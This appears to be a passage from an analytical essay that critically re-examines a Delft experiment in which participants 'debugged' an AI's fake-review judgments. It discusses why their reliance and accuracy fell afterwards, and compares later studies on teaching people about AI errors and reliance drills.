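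The researchers also counted the people who did about as well as the AI or better in the second set, leaving out anyone who had agreed with it on every review. There were 14 in the good-to-bad group, 9 each in the random-order and bad-to-good groups, and 11 in the control group. The researchers call this partial support for the hypothesis, although the difference was not significant.

It is very weak support. The groups were nearly equal in size, and chance alone would usually produce differences at least this large (a standard test on the four counts gives a p-value of about 0.6). The count also depends on the researchers' cutoff for a high score and discards most of the information in the scores. The good-to-bad group had only three more high scorers than the control group, which had no debugging exercise.

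Confidence followed the expected pattern more closely. It rose after the exercise in the good-to-bad group and dipped in the bad-to-good and random-order groups, but the dip soon disappeared. He and colleagues present these changes as an exploratory observation, without a significance test. Seeing the AI's failures first may have briefly lowered people's confidence, but the experiment gives little evidence that it changed how they used the AI's advice.

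## Why reliance fell, and whether the exercise caused it

The experiment doesn't establish that the debugging exercise made people worse at using the AI. The debugging groups' accuracy and RAIR fell relative to their own earlier scores, but people might have done worse on the second ten reviews anyway because they were tired by then.

### The control group

The control group was there to test for effects of practice or tiredness, which should have changed its members' scores too. They judged the same eight reviews in the middle of the study, but without feedback. Gaole He and colleagues included this group when they tested the order of the debugging tasks, and found no significant difference between the four groups in how much reliance changed. But they don't report the control group's accuracy or reliance before and after the middle tasks, and neither does Bharos in his thesis.

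The published averages give a rough estimate of the control group's overall accuracy. Across both sets of reviews, accuracy was 0.64 for all participants and about 0.65 for the debugging groups, so the control group's was roughly 0.61 (between 0.57 and 0.64, given the rounding). The debugging groups scored 0.63 after the exercise, so even after their scores fell, they were probably about as accurate as the control group was over the whole study.

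The control group's average estimate of the AI's score, calculated the same way, rose from about 5.25 to 5.46 out of ten. The debugging groups' average fell from 5.99 to 5.90. The groups were therefore about 0.7 apart before the researchers treated them differently. That gap must be due to chance, and it then narrowed, as chance gaps usually do. If accuracy followed the same pattern, some of the debugging groups' fall was just a return toward the average.

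None of this shows that the exercise was harmless. A test across four groups can easily miss a difference between the control group and the other three. Comparing the 177 debugging participants directly with the 57 control participants would be more sensitive, and the public dataset should make that possible. It still might not settle the question, because the margin of error would be five or six percentage points, judging by the p-value for the fall in accuracy, and accuracy fell by only four.

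### Which advice people stopped following

The averages for agreement and accuracy also determine how often people ended up with the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. For the debugging groups, they imply the following:

| Final answers matching the AI | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (8 reviews) | 5.75 | 5.45 |
| When the AI was wrong (2 reviews) | 1.05 | 1.15 |

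People followed less of the good advice but about as much of the bad, since the change in the bottom row is small enough to come from rounding. If the exercise had made them more critical in a useful way, they should have followed less of the bad advice.

Lower reliance can explain only part of the fall in accuracy, though He and colleagues suggest it as a possible explanation. On average, people agreed with the AI on 0.2 fewer reviews but got 0.4 fewer right. Each lost agreement can reduce the number of correct answers by at most one, so the rest of the fall must come from people choosing less well which advice to follow.

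### Explanations for the decline

Gaole He and colleagues mainly explain the fall by suggesting that participants saw the AI's weaknesses too early and formed a bad first impression, as people had in earlier studies. That fits the bad-to-good group best, but accuracy fell in the other groups too. In the random-order and good-to-bad groups combined, agreement with the AI hardly changed (about 0.67 to 0.66), while accuracy dropped from about 0.67 to 0.63. Participants had also just judged ten reviews with the AI's help, so the exercise wasn't their first impression of it, though it was the first time they found out whether its advice was right.

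The amount of failure may matter more than its timing. Bharos warns that too much exposure to an AI's weaknesses can discourage people from using it. This AI was wrong on half of the debugging tasks, compared with a fifth of the main reviews, so participants who believed the feedback had good reason to follow the AI less. But if they had concluded that the AI was wrong half the time, their estimates of its score should have moved towards five out of ten, and they barely changed. The estimates were already close to six, so the experiment could have missed a small shift.

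The exercise may also have lowered reliance by making later highlights less convincing. He and colleagues cite an argument by Weina Jin and colleagues that people trust an AI more when its explanations look plausible, and participants had just spent eight tasks correcting the colours of words like "Hotel" and "the". There is some support for this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, but they relied less on the wrong answers when an explanation was inconsistent.

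In that experiment, a flaw in the explanation helped people reject bad answers. The Delft exercise gave participants no such clue, because the researchers balanced the tasks so that the AI was right equally often with informative and uninformative highlights. Someone who learned to distrust strange highlights would have rejected good and bad advice alike. This could explain why people followed less of the good advice, but not why they followed as much of the bad. It remains a guess, because the researchers didn't ask participants how plausible they found the highlights.

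Reliance may have fallen because people were tired or had stopped trying. Bharos notes that a task this hard can discourage participants and lead some of them to guess. A tired person may also keep their first answer because reconsidering takes effort, which would look like distrust of the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a similar decline in a separate experiment, where people discussed possible misinformation with a chatbot and then judged items alone, in sessions spread over four weeks. Their unaided accuracy fell faster within a session (7.7 percentage points per step) than between sessions (3.5 points), which the researchers attribute at least partly to fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot.

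The Delft team set minimum times for each task and excluded everyone who failed an attention check. These measures catch people who aren't reading, but not people who read the review and then don't make the effort to reconsider. Tiredness that built up simply with time should have caused a decline in the control group as well. If debugging was more tiring than ordinary judging, the exercise did cause the decline, but through tiredness rather than by teaching people about the AI. The researchers asked only the debugging groups how demanding the middle tasks had been, so nobody can compare how demanding the two activities were.

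Tiredness explains the pattern of answers at least as well as the other explanations, because it could make people choose less carefully without making them more suspicious. The evidence for it isn't strong, though, because the changes are small and several of these causes could have contributed.

### Confidence and trust

The AI's disagreement lowered participants' confidence about as much as its agreement raised it. Their confidence fell even when they switched to the AI's answer, by 0.34 points on the five-point scale when the switch was right and 0.23 when it was wrong. So participants seem to have taken the advice seriously, including when they rejected it, which would be unexpected if they had come to feel superior to the AI.

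Gaole He and colleagues interpret the loss of confidence as a sign that people relied more on themselves when the AI disagreed. This reasoning is hard to follow, because a person who loses confidence in an answer may also change it. The averages also combine all four groups and both sets of reviews, so we can't tell from them whether the exercise changed anything.

The trust questionnaire doesn't help much to explain the fall in reliance either. Ratings did not change significantly after the exercise, which is some evidence against the idea that participants trusted the AI much less after seeing it fail. But participants with a greater general tendency to trust automation gave this AI higher ratings (correlations of 0.17 to 0.30) without relying on it significantly more. Since the ratings were a poor guide to reliance, reliance could have changed while the ratings stayed the same.

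### Did participants think they were better than the AI?

He and colleagues connect the result to their earlier work on the illusion of competence. They argue that people who overrate themselves and underrate the AI end up with a sense of superiority over it, and so reject its advice. Their evidence is a comparison of participants by accuracy on the first ten reviews:

| Average for each group | Lowest quarter | Middle half | Top quarter |
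|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the AI's score (actual score: 8) | 4.69 | 5.84 | 6.85 |
| Typical error in that estimate | 3.31 | 2.29 | 1.32 |
| Estimate of own score with AI help | 5.98 | 6.65 | 7.29 |
| Typical error in that estimate | 2.24 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| Correct answers rated "very confident" | 0.86 | 2.06 | 2.08 |

Every group thought it had done better than the AI, and the lowest scorers thought so by the widest margin, about 1.3 reviews. The researchers conclude that underestimating the AI may be the main cause of under-reliance.

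The average participant, however, judged their own score about right and mainly underrated the AI. The lowest-scoring quarter misjudged themselves more, but the researchers picked that group for its low scores, which raises the same problem as in their 2023 study.

Low scorers would also underrate the AI without any sense of superiority. Nobody had told participants how accurate it was, and Lu and Yin had found that people in this position judge an AI partly by how often it agrees with them. Suppose someone's first answers are right half the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will agree with an AI that is right 80% of the time on

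(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.50

of the reviews. Someone whose first answers are right 75% of the time will agree with it on 65%. If both treat agreement as a sign of quality, they will give the AI 5 and 6.5 out of ten, not far from the estimates of the lowest and top quarters.

This is still a mistake, because people who find a task hard shouldn't judge the AI by their own answers. But to make it, they only need to be unaware of how often they are wrong. This also makes the direction of cause and effect unclear. Underrating the AI could lead people to reject good advice, but being bad at the task could lower both their scores and their opinion of the AI.

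The bigger difficulty is that people already felt superior to the AI before the exercise, so that feeling can't explain a change unless it grew. In the debugging groups as a whole it shrank, with the average gap between people's estimates of their own score and the AI's narrowing from 0.78 reviews to 0.61. The gap widened slightly in the bad-to-good group, where reliance fell most clearly, but the increase from 0.81 to 0.96 is too small to be strong evidence. An illusion of competence may help explain why people rejected good advice throughout the study, but there is little sign that it explains why they rejected more of it later.

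### The study in He's dissertation

Chapter 4 of Gaole He's 2025 dissertation, "Developing Critical Mindset with Debugging AI systems", covers the experiment. The chapter is in a part on correcting people's perceptions of competence, which also includes the 2023 study and an attempt to explain an AI's accuracy through analogies. It repeats the paper's results and its conclusion that these results do not rule out a benefit from debugging.

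In the final chapter, He again suggests that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses may have reduced reliance, and repeats the 2023 study's advice to show the AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses. He also recommends that designers check a tutorial meant to correct one bias before giving it to a broad group, which is good advice whatever caused the decline. The chapter also warns designers against leaving a bad first impression, but this warning has weaker support because the order of the tasks made no significant difference.

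The dissertation's summary links over-reliance to misjudging the AI's competence, and under-reliance to misjudging one's own. The debugging study doesn't fit that division, because He and colleagues blamed under-reliance on participants underestimating the AI.

A later chapter describes a similar trade-off in a fact-checking experiment with 233 people. Gaole He found that breaking the decision into visible steps could help when the AI's advice was misleading. He thinks this encouraged a critical attitude but may also have led people to reject good advice.

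### Later attempts to teach people about AI errors

Experiments with language models have since tested more directly how people respond to an adviser's record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one.

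Among the students whose adviser was right half the time, the share who adopted its answer when it disagreed with them fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. With an adviser that was always right, the share rose from 80% to 95%. These results make it more plausible that eight debugging tasks with a 50% failure rate could reduce reliance. They also make the small Delft decline more puzzling, although advice in a conversation is very different from a label with coloured words.

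On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's first answer, and the researchers chose a question the student had felt unsure about. The model persuaded 95% of students when it had always been right before, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had always been wrong. But students were no better at resisting false answers than true ones. They adopted 82% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and their accuracy went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it.

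Feedback was essential to this learning. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The Delft exercise gave feedback, so a lack of it during training can't explain the failure.

General lessons about AI have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong half the time. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text may have made students reject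 more correct advice, a problem He and colleagues also saw in their own experiment.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports better results from a workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days after the workshop, pupils who had attended gave better answers on science problems than pupils at the same school who had not, and judged more accurately whether answers were correct. However, the researchers assigned pupils by class schedule, so the trained group may have been better at science to begin with. They also did not test whether the benefit lasted.

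Another approach is to teach people which kinds of questions a model gets wrong. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, and it did not improve people's accuracy when they used the model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues repeated the lesson but measured whether people could predict when the model would fail. Of their 20 participants, 18 improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

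The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions before and after the lesson, so some of the gain may come from practice. The lesson also made predictions worse on some topics. On questions about moral scenarios, participants' accuracy in predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit. Stringham and colleagues had first tried to recruit through Prolific, as the Delft team did, but many people in their pilot gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the instructions, so they recruited doctoral students and their friends instead. This gives some support to the view that paid online participants may not engage with a demanding exercise.

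People can get better at predicting an AI's errors without scoring higher, because they may doubt its advice and still have no better answer, especially when judging fake reviews. In the Delft experiment, Gaole He and colleagues measured accuracy, reliance and estimates of the AI's total score, but they didn't ask participants after the exercise whether each piece of advice was right. Participants could have become better at spotting doubtful advice without most of these measures showing it, although the number of wrong answers they accepted doesn't suggest that they did.

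In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted misinformation into a model's answers to find out who relied too much on the model, and watched how people worked. Those who accepted little of the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently once they had checked the model's answer, while those who accepted more kept going back to the model's answers. These are differences between people, so they don't show that teaching the careful habits would reduce overreliance.

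Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose making such tests routine at work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly adds mistakes to the AI advice given to an employee. The employee passes by noticing and rejecting them, and the organisation can offer training to those who fail. The proposal uses a hypothetical medical case and has no experimental results. The drill would also miss the problem that worried He and colleagues, because an employee who rejected all of the AI's advice would always pass. It would need to also measure how much good advice people reject.
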